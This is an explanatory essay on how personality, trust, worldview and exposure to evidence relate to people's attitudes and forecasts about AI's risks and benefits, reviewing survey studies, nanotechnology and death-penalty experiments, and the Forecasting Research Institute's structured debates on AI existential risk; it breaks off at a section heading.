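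For some people, the belief about the end of the world may also come from their view of AI. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2050 will answer that the end is near, that humans will cause it and that technological risk is severe. But this can't explain why similar beliefs predict worry about supply chains. The survey covered only risks, so it can't show whether people who expect the end soon think AI's benefits will outweigh its harms.

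### What personality explains

Other surveys measure personality and attitudes to AI in the same people, and most report the results as correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so an *r* of 0.3 means 9%. Suppose outlook and attitude to AI correlate at 0.3 and both follow a bell curve. Of two people picked at random, the one with the more optimistic outlook will also have the more favourable view of AI about 60% of the time. With no correlation, it would be 50%.

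Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, is the obvious trait for testing whether gloomy people fear AI. It is one of the "Big Five" traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality, along with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness (being warm and cooperative).

Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* found that people who were less neurotic, less lonely, more agreeable or more familiar with technology had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. "P(doom)" usually means a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, but this study used it for strongly negative attitudes. The 402 US participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). They took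 the survey in June 2023, and one group first spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot.

Neuroticism predicts much less in some other samples. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, surveyed 298 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They measured attitudes with 12 statements about beliefs, feelings and intentions towards AI, half positive and half negative. Neuroticism correlated with a favourable attitude at −0.07, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. Talik (2025), in *What Does the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence Depend On?*, found a correlation of −0.11 among 922 Polish adults, and a separate anxiety scale had essentially no correlation with attitudes.

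| Measure | Study | Correlation with a favourable view of AI | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Stein and colleagues | 0.22 | 4.8% |
| Conspiracy mentality | Stein and colleagues | −0.22 | 4.8% |
| Neuroticism | Stein and colleagues | −0.07 | 0.5% |
| Positive orientation | Talik | 0.15 | 2.3% |
| Neuroticism | Talik | −0.11 | 1.2% |
| Agreeableness | Talik | −0.03 | 0.1% |
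| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Talik | 0.32 | 10.2% |
| Perceived effect of AI on one's own life | Talik | 0.43 | 18.5% |

In Talik's Polish sample, how much respondents thought they knew about AI and how much they felt it already affected their lives predicted their views of it far better than personality did. Agreeableness mattered in the American sample but not in the Polish one. Findings on extraversion are just as inconsistent. Schepman and Rodway's *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (2022) found that introverts in the UK had more favourable views. Park and Woo's *Who Likes Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a survey of 1,530 South Koreans, similarly linked extraversion to negative emotions about AI. In the American sample, extraversion made no difference.

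Neuroticism is a bit more consistent, since nearly every correlation is in the same direction. Purdue University reports that the most neurotic people in the Korean study also felt the most negative about AI. More neurotic people probably do tend to dislike AI more, but in the samples with published correlations, neuroticism accounts for only about 1% of the variation in attitudes to AI, or less.

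### Trust and conspiracy beliefs

Trust predicts attitudes to AI better than neuroticism does. Stein and colleagues measured "conspiracy mentality" by asking, for example, whether people think the public never hears about many important events. People who scored higher had less favourable attitudes to AI. Age, gender and all the personality measures, including conspiracy mentality, together explained 14% of the variation in attitudes. Conspiracy mentality accounted for 4 of those 14 percentage points.

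Schepman and Rodway surveyed 300 people in the UK, measuring trust in people and distrust of corporations as separate traits. They also scored attitudes to AI's benefits and drawbacks separately. With everything else held the same, a rise of one standard deviation in trust in people was associated with a change of 0.16 standard deviations in attitudes to AI's benefits and a statistically insignificant 0.07 in attitudes to its drawbacks. For distrust of corporations, the figures were −0.16 and −0.32, respectively.

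These figures are calculated with other traits held fixed, so squaring them doesn't give the share of variation explained. Schepman and Rodway instead added groups of measures one at a time. Age, gender, education and computer skill explained 14.3% of the variation in views of AI's benefits. Personality added 4.5 percentage points and trust another 5.2. For views of AI's drawbacks, the first four measures explained only 2.5%, and personality and trust added 9.9 points each.

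Some of the link with corporate distrust is almost built into the questions. The drawbacks scale includes questions about whether organisations use AI unethically and whether AI is used to spy on people, and anyone who thinks corporations are driven by greed will tend to say yes. But unlike an anxious temperament, distrust can also be a reason for a forecast, since companies build most advanced AI and evidence that they behave badly is relevant to how it will turn out. A survey that measures only the level of distrust can't show whether it came from temperament or from following the news.

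*What governs attitudes towards AI*, a survey of 3,524 US adults, identifies individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and scepticism about technology as important drivers of attitudes across six uses of AI. Expecting AI to be beneficial made people more favourable to using it but didn't affect their views on how to govern it.

### Optimism that ignores danger

Montag and colleagues, in *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025), tried to measure "AI pessimism aversion", their term for an overly rosy view of AI's benefits that comes from neglecting its dangers. They surveyed an international sample of 543 people and measured their locus of control, which is how far people feel that they, rather than outside forces, control their lives. People who felt more in control liked AI more, and pessimism aversion statistically accounted for part of that link.

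This is hard to interpret because pessimism aversion overlapped strongly with simple questions about whether people had positive or negative attitudes to AI. Using it to explain why some people like AI may therefore be close to circular. The definition also assumes that the optimism is a mistake. Researchers can't use a questionnaire to distinguish someone who avoids thinking about AI's dangers from someone who has studied them and thinks they are small, unless they already know how large the dangers are.

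Montag and colleagues found that risk aversion and pessimism aversion were largely independent, although they had expected people who dislike risk to show less pessimism aversion. General risk aversion did matter in the larger US survey, which asked about particular uses of AI and how to govern them. Disliking risk may affect what people want done about AI without making them expect worse outcomes.

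### Optimism scales and beliefs about the world

Al-Hawe and Abuhmaidan measured a trait closer to the ordinary meaning of optimism than those discussed so far. They gave 400 students at the University of Jordan a general optimism and pessimism scale and a questionnaire on AI anxiety. In *The Relationship between Artificial Intelligence Anxiety and the Optimism and Pessimism* (2026), they report that optimistic students were less anxious about AI and pessimistic students more so. They used a convenience sample of students who were easy to reach, so the result may not apply even to other students at the university.

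Talik's measure of positive orientation, which combines optimism with self-esteem and life satisfaction, explained about 2% of the variation in Polish attitudes. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger survey, of 30,994 people in 35 countries, to test whether optimism predicted accepting an AI as a companion, mental health adviser, doctor or teacher for their child. People rated their optimism about their own future in one question, on a scale from 1 to 10. Optimism made a small but reliable difference. Trust in online information mattered more, and countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for individual traits. But someone can be hopeful about their own life and gloomy about the world, and letting a chatbot help with a minor problem isn't a forecast of what AI will do to society.

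A questionnaire about the world as a whole would come closer to measuring a general outlook. Clifton, Baker and colleagues (2018) developed one with 99 items in *Primal World Beliefs*. Primal world beliefs are very general beliefs about what the world is like, such as that it is dangerous or beautiful. The researchers gathered candidates from sources including tweets and historical texts, then used statistical analysis to find which ones go together. They identified 26 beliefs, including three broad ones that the world is safe, enticing and alive. Narrower beliefs concern whether the world is getting better and whether people can improve it.

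People's answers are quite stable, with scores taken 19 months apart correlating at 0.77 on average. Believing that the world is safe correlated with optimism at 0.61. That is 37% of the variance, far more than any personality trait explains in attitudes to AI. Clifton and colleagues suggest that optimists and pessimists may both be realists who disagree about what the world is like. If so, some of what looks like disposition is worldview, which people could debate using evidence.

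No published study appears to have tested whether primal world beliefs predict forecasts of AI, though the inventory seems well suited to the question. Someone who thinks the world is safe and tends to recover from damage could read about an AI accident and expect people to fix the problem, while a person who sees the world as fragile could expect worse to follow. There also appears to be no published study comparing scores on a standard optimism scale, such as the Life Orientation Test, with the probabilities people give for AI's long-run outcomes.

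### Why attitudes can't stand in for forecasts

An attitude score can reveal very little about a person's forecast. Ben, who gives AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, would presumably disagree that AI will take over the world. So might someone who puts the chance at 5%, more than 40 times his figure. Ana, who puts it at 20%, could still enjoy using AI and agree that it solves many problems, and Stein and colleagues' questionnaire would count both answers towards a favourable attitude.

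Even if the correlations carried over to probabilities, they would explain only a small part of a disagreement as large as Ana and Ben's. Suppose forecasters' odds of catastrophe vary so widely that one standard deviation is a factor of ten. Stein and colleagues' 14% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between attitudes and all their predictors combined. At that strength, moving from one standard deviation below average on the predictors to one above would multiply the expected odds by about 5.6. A correlation of 0.6, about as strong as the one between optimism and seeing the world as safe, would multiply them by 16. Ana's odds are 208 times Ben's.

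The published correlations may also be too high or too low. In most of these surveys, people describe themselves and their view of AI in one sitting, often on similar scales, so a bad mood can make both sets of answers more negative. If mood accounted for 15% of the variation in scores on each questionnaire, it alone would produce a correlation of 0.15, as large as the one Talik found for positive orientation. Talik checked for this kind of bias and found that a single factor accounted for 26% of the variation across all the answers, below Talik's 40% threshold for concern. But a much smaller bias could still produce a correlation of 0.15.

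Crude measurement, by contrast, makes correlations look weaker than they are. Talik used a personality test with only two questions per trait, and answers to the two questions didn't always agree well. If the neuroticism score was as unreliable as the least reliable of the five trait scores, correcting for this would strengthen its correlation with attitudes from −0.11 to about −0.17, which would still explain only about 3% of the variance in attitudes. Talik also removed 102 of the original 1,024 respondents as statistical outliers, and some of them may have had the most extreme outlooks.

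Small samples help explain the inconsistent results. With 300 people, researchers will detect a true correlation of 0.1 only about 40% of the time, so two such surveys can easily produce different results on whether a trait matters. The samples were also often unrepresentative. Almost two-thirds of Stein and colleagues' participants were men, while *The Roles of Personality Traits, AI Anxiety, and Demographic Factors* (2022) covered 350 people in Turkey, 74% of them female, with an average age of 24. Schepman and Rodway's participants answered in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and may have been picturing technology quite different from today's.

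These surveys also can't show what causes what, because they measured outlook and attitudes toward AI at about the same time. Loneliness might make people wary of AI, but someone who has lost work to AI could become both lonelier and more hostile to it. Money troubles could make a person gloomy about everything, including AI.

Knowledge is a particular problem because different kinds seem to go with different views. Poles who said they knew more about AI were more favourable, which fits the FRI and Pew surveys, where experts were more optimistic than the public. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may worry people, or worried people may seek them out. Either way, researchers who don't measure what people know could mistake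 the effects of knowledge for those of temperament.

### A fairer test

Researchers could measure outlook first, with the primal world beliefs inventory and a standard optimism scale, and then wait several months before mentioning AI so that a passing mood couldn't affect both sets of answers. They would then ask for the probabilities of large benefits as well as catastrophes, allowing answers in fractions of a percent. They would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, and nearly 800 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.1. FRI's panel would suit this study because it already surveys the same people repeatedly.

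The same people should also forecast things unrelated to AI, such as pandemics, wars and child mortality. If those who see the world as dangerous were gloomier only about AI, their beliefs about AI would be a likelier explanation than their general outlook.

Researchers should test knowledge with questions that have right answers, because optimists may overestimate how much they know. They would need separate questions on how AI works and on the main arguments about its risks. Controlling for knowledge could hide part of outlook's effect, since a pessimist may choose to read more about disasters, so they should report the link between outlook and forecasts both with and without that control.

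## Experiments: do people with different outlooks read the same evidence differently?

Surveys can show that distrustful people think worse of AI, but not whether they have read different things or read the same things differently. In an experiment, researchers choose the information and decide at random who gets it. If those who read it then differ on average from those who didn't by more than chance would produce, the information caused the difference. But researchers can't assign outlook at random. If two groups with different values react differently to the same text, the cause could be their values or something that tends to go with those values, such as the news they follow.

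### A technology few people had heard of

This question is easier to test with a technology that people haven't yet made up their minds about. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of about 1,850 Americans on nanotechnology, which makes materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. About 80% had heard little or nothing about it.

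The researchers were testing a theory called cultural cognition, which holds that people find it easier to believe an activity is safe if they admire it and dangerous if they look down on it. They measured what they call cultural worldviews with 12 questions on a scale from hierarchical to egalitarian and 18 on a scale from individualist to communitarian. These worldviews are preferences about how society should be organised, so they are closer to values than to beliefs about how the world works. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan suspects that the questions would work poorly outside the United States.

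About 1,500 participants read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 also read a paragraph on its benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and better medical treatment, and a paragraph on its risks. The risks were that some of the materials might be harmful to breathe in or bad for the environment, and that invisible monitoring devices could threaten privacy. Everyone then compared the risks and benefits on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

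The extra information, which was balanced, made no difference overall, with an average of 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it. But it divided two groups that had roughly agreed when they knew almost nothing. Hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it, while egalitarian communitarians averaged 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it.

Kahan also gives a far more dramatic version of this result, based on a simulation from a statistical model rather than a count of participants. In the simulation, 61% of both groups thought the benefits were greater when they had no information. With the information, 86% of one group and 23% of the other thought so. In the raw averages, the gap between the groups changed by only 0.32 on a four-point scale, and even the informed egalitarian communitarians still leaned slightly toward the benefits. If the four combinations of values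 were about equally common, each informed group had fewer than 90 people. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a significant result in the expected direction.

Even if the split is real, it doesn't show that the groups came to believe different facts. Two readers could agree on how likely invisible monitoring devices are, while one cares more about privacy and the other about cheaper energy. People's answers about net effect, such as whether benefits outweigh risks, depend on both how likely they think the outcomes are and how much they value them.

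The experiment gives clearer evidence about familiarity. People who had known little about nanotechnology averaged 2.51 whether or not they read the two paragraphs. This counts against the "familiarity hypothesis", described in the published version of the study, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), that support would grow as more people heard of nanotechnology. The hypothesis came from polls which found that people who knew about nanotechnology mostly liked it. In the experiment, people who already knew about it were also less worried about mad cow disease, nuclear power and private gun ownership, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. People who don't worry much about technology are probably more likely to read about it. The same could be true of AI, since people who say they know more about it also tend to view it more favourably.

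### Two judgments from one feeling

Few participants knew anything about nanotechnology, but 89% were willing to say whether its risks or its benefits were greater. Kahan and Rejeski (2009) report in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* that the best predictor of participants' answers was how nanotechnology made them feel, rated from "very bad" to "very good". This rating predicted their answers about twice as strongly as how much they said they knew.

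*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people often judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from a single overall feeling about it, a shortcut the paper calls the affect heuristic. If this is right, good news about a technology's benefits should make it seem safer, even when the news doesn't mention safety.

They tested this on just over 200 students at the University of Oregon, who rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short passage about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, the passages described high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits, but never both risks and benefits. Passages about high benefits lowered the average risk rating for all three technologies. A passage about the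 safety of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised its average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

Individual students were much less consistent. The passages changed the intended rating only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases and in the opposite direction in 23%. No group rated the technologies twice without reading anything, so some of this movement may be noise. But *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two larger studies that replicated the main result.

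It's less clear that feeling is the cause. Someone who reads that an industry is closely regulated might reasonably infer that it is well run, and therefore both safer and more useful. The passage on nuclear power's benefits also mentioned freedom from oil imports, which some readers might count as a reduction in risk. Finucane and colleagues also had 54 Australian students rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. When the students had about five seconds per rating, those who thought an item more beneficial tended to think it less risky, with an average correlation of −0.37. When they could take as long as they liked, the correlation was only −0.12. This fits the idea that people use a mental shortcut, and it suggests that the shortcut matters less for forecasters who spend an hour or more on their answers than for people filling in a quick poll.

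For AI's net effect, the danger is that people count the same evidence twice. Take the person who gives a good outcome worth +10 a 95% chance and a catastrophe worth −100 a 5% chance, for an expected net effect of +4.5. Suppose a study of AI in medicine convinces this person that the good outcome is worth +12. The expected net effect should rise to +6.4. But if the good news also makes AI feel safer, and the person's estimate of catastrophe slips to 3%, it rises to

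0.97 × 12 + 0.03 × (−100) = 11.64 − 3 = +8.64.

More than half the improvement then comes from a change for which the study gave no evidence. A frightening story about AI could have the reverse effect, making AI's medical benefits seem smaller. So when someone reports high benefits and low risks, these may not be two separate reasons for optimism.

### Mixed evidence and the death penalty

People with strong views may read evidence even more selectively. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 Stanford students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Both sides rated the study they agreed with as better conducted and more convincing, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation. Both also said they had become more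 sure of their original view.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online and got much the same answers. But they point out two flaws in the original study. The students reported how their opinions had changed, instead of stating their opinions before and after. Everyone also saw the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found polarisation.

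Guess and Coppock therefore added groups who read other combinations of studies, including some who read two inconclusive ones. The last row of the table uses that comparison.

| Measure | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rating for the quality of the pro-deterrence study, 1979 | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| The same, Guess and Coppock | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty, 1979 | +1.5 | −1.7 |
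| The same, Guess and Coppock | +2.6 | −3.1 |
| Effect of mixed evidence on belief in deterrence, compared with inconclusive evidence (seven-point scale) | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Supporters and opponents disagreed about which study was better and said their views had moved in opposite directions. Yet mixed evidence made both groups slightly more likely to believe in deterrence, although the estimate for supporters is too imprecise to rule out no effect. One-sided evidence had a larger effect. Supporters and opponents who read two studies in favour of deterrence believed in it about a point more than those who read two against it.

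Guess and Coppock also ran experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. Across all three topics, 23 of their 24 estimates for supporters and opponents were in the direction of the information, though only 11 were statistically significant. People with opposite views mostly shifted in the same direction but still disagreed, as Bayes' rule predicts for people who start from different priors and interpret the evidence the same way.

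Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found that reading mixed evidence does polarise people, but infrequently. In *The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence*, Bardolph and Coulson (2018) asked 141 students to read three arguments on each side of animal testing or the death penalty. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger, and the stronger this bias, the further they tended to shift towards that side. But the quality of the arguments, as rated by earlier participants, also changed their minds. How much the students knew about the issue didn't predict how biased their ratings were.

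Bardolph and Coulson also found that people's answers drifted towards the middle of the scale on a subject they had read nothing about. Researchers who only compare opinions before and after people read the evidence could mistake this drift for open-mindedness, or miss some real polarisation because of it.

### Bias, or different ideas of what to trust

People can respond in the right direction to every piece of evidence and still move apart if they weigh the pieces differently. Suppose two readers both start at 50% that nanotechnology will do more good than harm. One gives the paragraph on benefits a likelihood ratio of 2 and the paragraph on risks a ratio of 1/1.5, and ends at 57%. The other gives them ratios of 1.5 and 1/2, and ends at 43%. Both become more hopeful after reading about the benefits and less hopeful after reading about the risks, but they end 14 points apart.

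Many psychologists would attribute the different weights to motivated reasoning, meaning that people reject information because it contradicts what they already believe. Druckman and McGrath (2019) reviewed the research on climate change in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*. They argue that the findings can be explained equally well by people trying to be accurate but disagreeing about which evidence is credible.

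This could explain a lot of biased assimilation. Someone with good grounds for thinking that the death penalty deters murder has some reason to suspect a study that finds otherwise, and the formal work on Bayesian polarisation shows that such a reader needn't be making a mistake. This explanation is harder to apply to nanotechnology, since most participants had no earlier beliefs about it. But they could have used their views about industry, regulators and older technologies to decide which paragraph to take more seriously.

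Another nanotechnology experiment that Kahan and Rejeski describe tested trust directly. The researchers attributed the arguments to fictional policy experts, and participants tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. When both sides had experts with each set of values, participants with different values disagreed less. An expert's views on equality are poor evidence about whether a particle is toxic, but the participants knew little else about these experts, and it isn't absurd to rely on people who seem to share your concerns.

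Trust and bias are hard to separate, because a person's outlook may determine whom they trust, but they call for different remedies. Tests by an independent evaluator might persuade a pessimist who dismisses an AI company's safety tests because the company ran them, but they won't help much if the pessimist is avoiding good news. Researchers could partly separate the two by first describing a study's methods and authors, then asking readers how much a good or a bad result would matter, and only then revealing the result. A reader who then rated the study lower would have to explain what changed.

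### Experiments on AI

The largest relevant experiments on AI tested the effects of different headlines, rather than how people with different outlooks read the same ones. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich report three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described harms it already causes, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them more. This is evidence against the claim, often made by critics, that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms.

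Reading a few headlines can change how worried people say they are about AI, and worrying about one danger doesn't necessarily make them worry less about another. But headlines mix evidence with emphasis, and a person's level of worry isn't an estimate of how likely harm is. The main results also compare people who saw different headlines, so they can't show whether optimists and pessimists read the same headline differently.

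No published experiment, including any from 2025 or 2026, appears to have measured people's general outlook, shown them the same evidence about AI, and compared how much their forecasts of its net effect changed. The nanotechnology and death penalty studies make it plausible that outlook would affect how people respond to such evidence, but they don't show how large the effect would be for AI, which people now know far better than Americans knew nanotechnology in 2006.

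The text shown to participants would need careful wording, because emphasis can change how people respond. In another nanotechnology experiment, Kahan and Rejeski report, individualists saw greater benefits when the text emphasised consumer goods, while egalitarians and communitarians saw greater risks. The pattern reversed when the text emphasised monitoring pollution. Texts that presented nanotechnology as protection against frightening dangers, such as arsenic in groundwater, made nanotechnology seem riskier. A text about AI that emphasised new products, or defence against engineered pandemics, might have similar effects.

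Researchers would also need to ask for probabilities instead of ratings, and to compare the factor by which each person's odds change. Ana starts at 20% and Ben at 0.12%, so if they give a reassuring study the same weight, his estimate will fall by far fewer percentage points than hers, and he could seem to ignore the study.

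## Structured debate: why informed forecasters stay apart on AI risk

In the nanotechnology and death penalty experiments, participants read a page or two and answered straight away. Some might have changed their minds with weeks to think and someone to argue with. In a structured debate, researchers bring together people whose forecasts differ, give them time and a reason to persuade one another, and see whether their forecasts move closer together.

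### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They answered dozens of questions, some about the next two years and others about human extinction by 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasoning that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, FRI also tested bonuses for predicting what other participants would forecast.

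| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The expert figures for AI come from AI experts, and the totals come from experts in all the fields. A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of people die within five years.

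*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" after four months of discussion. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. The people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions, so their disagreement about 2100 doesn't seem to come from different expectations for the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

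Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more when their forecasts would not soon be tested. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between their short-run and long-run forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only after 2030 would forecast the same way. Overestimating how worried others were is a clearer mistake, but it is evidence about only the most worried participants.

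The debate itself may also have been poor. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* note that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants recall teams of mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and replies that took more than a week to arrive. One doubted that comment threads could ever have been enough for such complicated subjects.

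### Do people who fear AI fear everything?

Unlike respondents to most surveys of attitudes to AI, XPT participants assessed several unrelated dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that their answers were highly correlated across these dangers. Participants who thought AI more likely to cause disaster also tended to give higher probabilities for engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

The experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but their medians fit this pattern better when compared as ratios. The experts' median for extinction from AI was about 8 times the superforecasters', only slightly more than the ratio of about 7 for extinction from nuclear war (0.55% against 0.074%).

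A general belief that the world is fragile would produce both results, but so would several other factors. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement discuss all these dangers together. Some of the dangers are also connected, because someone who expects powerful AI may expect it to help people make biological weapons.

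Another possibility is that people differ in how they use small numbers. In a separate survey of the public, FRI found that estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when it asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. The format probably affects superforecasters and experts less. But if some people think of "very unlikely" as 1% and others as 0.001%, those who give higher forecasts on one subject will also give higher forecasts on every other, even if they all hold identical views about the world.

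The correlation is the best evidence so far that forecasts of AI risk partly reflect something general about the forecaster. It doesn't show whether this is disposition, worldview, social circle or a habitual way of using numbers. Because it covers only dangers, it also can't show whether the worried participants expected fewer benefits from AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the XPT suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI, or that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023, FRI therefore ran a smaller, more intensive debate as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change each other's minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the debate in detail.

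FRI chose 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put AI-caused extinction below 1% in the XPT and had explained themselves well. It also chose 11 "concerned" participants whom it expected to put existential catastrophe above 10%. These were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved them. Because FRI chose participants partly for their views, the study shows how these 22 people argued but not how common either view is among experts.

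The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world GDP below $1 trillion for at least a million years. They argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls every two weeks, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Sceptics also had a reading list and three question sessions with people who work on AI risk.

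| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Ana and Ben's forecasts in the earlier examples are the groups' final medians. The ratio between the groups' median odds fell modestly, from 333 to 208. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to respond. FRI had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so the debate may have contributed almost nothing to the change.

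Two participants with the same label could disagree more than two with different labels. The most worried sceptic's forecast (2%) was 20,000 times the least worried sceptic's, but close to that of the least worried concerned participant (2.4%).

One sceptic decided to raise a forecast of 0.000001% tenfold after thinking about the debate. On a call, this person guessed that there was a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change the forecast, and that it would almost certainly go up. The sceptic then realised that the forecast must already be too low. This follows from the martingale property, which says that a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts one expects to hold later. The revision is one of the few in the study that clearly came from reasoning about the forecast rather than from news.

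### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the groups hadn't engaged with each other or hadn't understood each other's arguments. To test this, FRI asked all participants at the end to name the three best arguments on each side.

Each side mostly described the other's reasons accurately. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants listed the same points when they described the sceptics' view. Sceptics correctly named rapid progress, the difficulty of controlling AI, and competition between developers as the concerned participants' reasons. But they also named an argument that group had hardly used, that people should be very careful about possible disasters, even unlikely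 ones.

This is decent evidence that the disagreement doesn't come from a simple misunderstanding. But someone can repeat an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems right for a survey of 22 people.

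It's also unclear how much a perfectly rational person should have moved. The participants mostly exchanged arguments the others had already heard and learned few new facts about AI. By Bayes' rule, such weak evidence can't overcome a 333-fold difference in odds.

### How much a question is worth

Perhaps the groups disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things by 2030. If so, finding out what happens by 2030 should bring their forecasts closer. FRI and the participants listed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's forecast for 2100. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four others. For each, they gave the probability of a "yes" and their probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". FRI calculated what their probability of catastrophe would have to be if the answer was "no".

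An alarming event isn't a good crux if it almost certainly won't happen. FRI's measure, the value of information (VOI), takes this into account by averaging over both answers. Write *C* for a "yes" on the crux and *U* for the catastrophe:

VOI = P(*C*) × KL[P(*U* given *C*), P(*U*)] + P(not *C*) × KL[P(*U* given not *C*), P(*U*)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability *a* is from an old probability *b*:

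KL[*a*, *b*] = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

It equals the expected gain in a forecaster's logarithmic score from switching from *b* to *a*, if *a* is right. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and considers a crux with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower the forecast to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the first change has a divergence of 0.0536 and the second 0.0025, so

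VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127.

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.244 to this person. Resolving the crux would be worth about 5% of that.

For the median concerned participant, the best question on the list was worth 5.3% as much as an oracle, and for the median sceptic, 9.5%. These figures are probably too high, because they use each person's highest result from more than 30 rough guesses. The best single question for each group as a whole was worth much less, at 2.4% for the median concerned participant and 1.2% for the median sceptic.

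In both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming much more worried. Concerned participants would learn most from well-known alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, becoming much less worried. The median sceptic would learn nothing from that change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that people they trust would change their minds only for a good reason, and weren't planning just to copy them. If so, each side doubted the other's reasoning, and Aumann's theorem gives no reason to expect such people to agree.

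### Would the answers bring them together?

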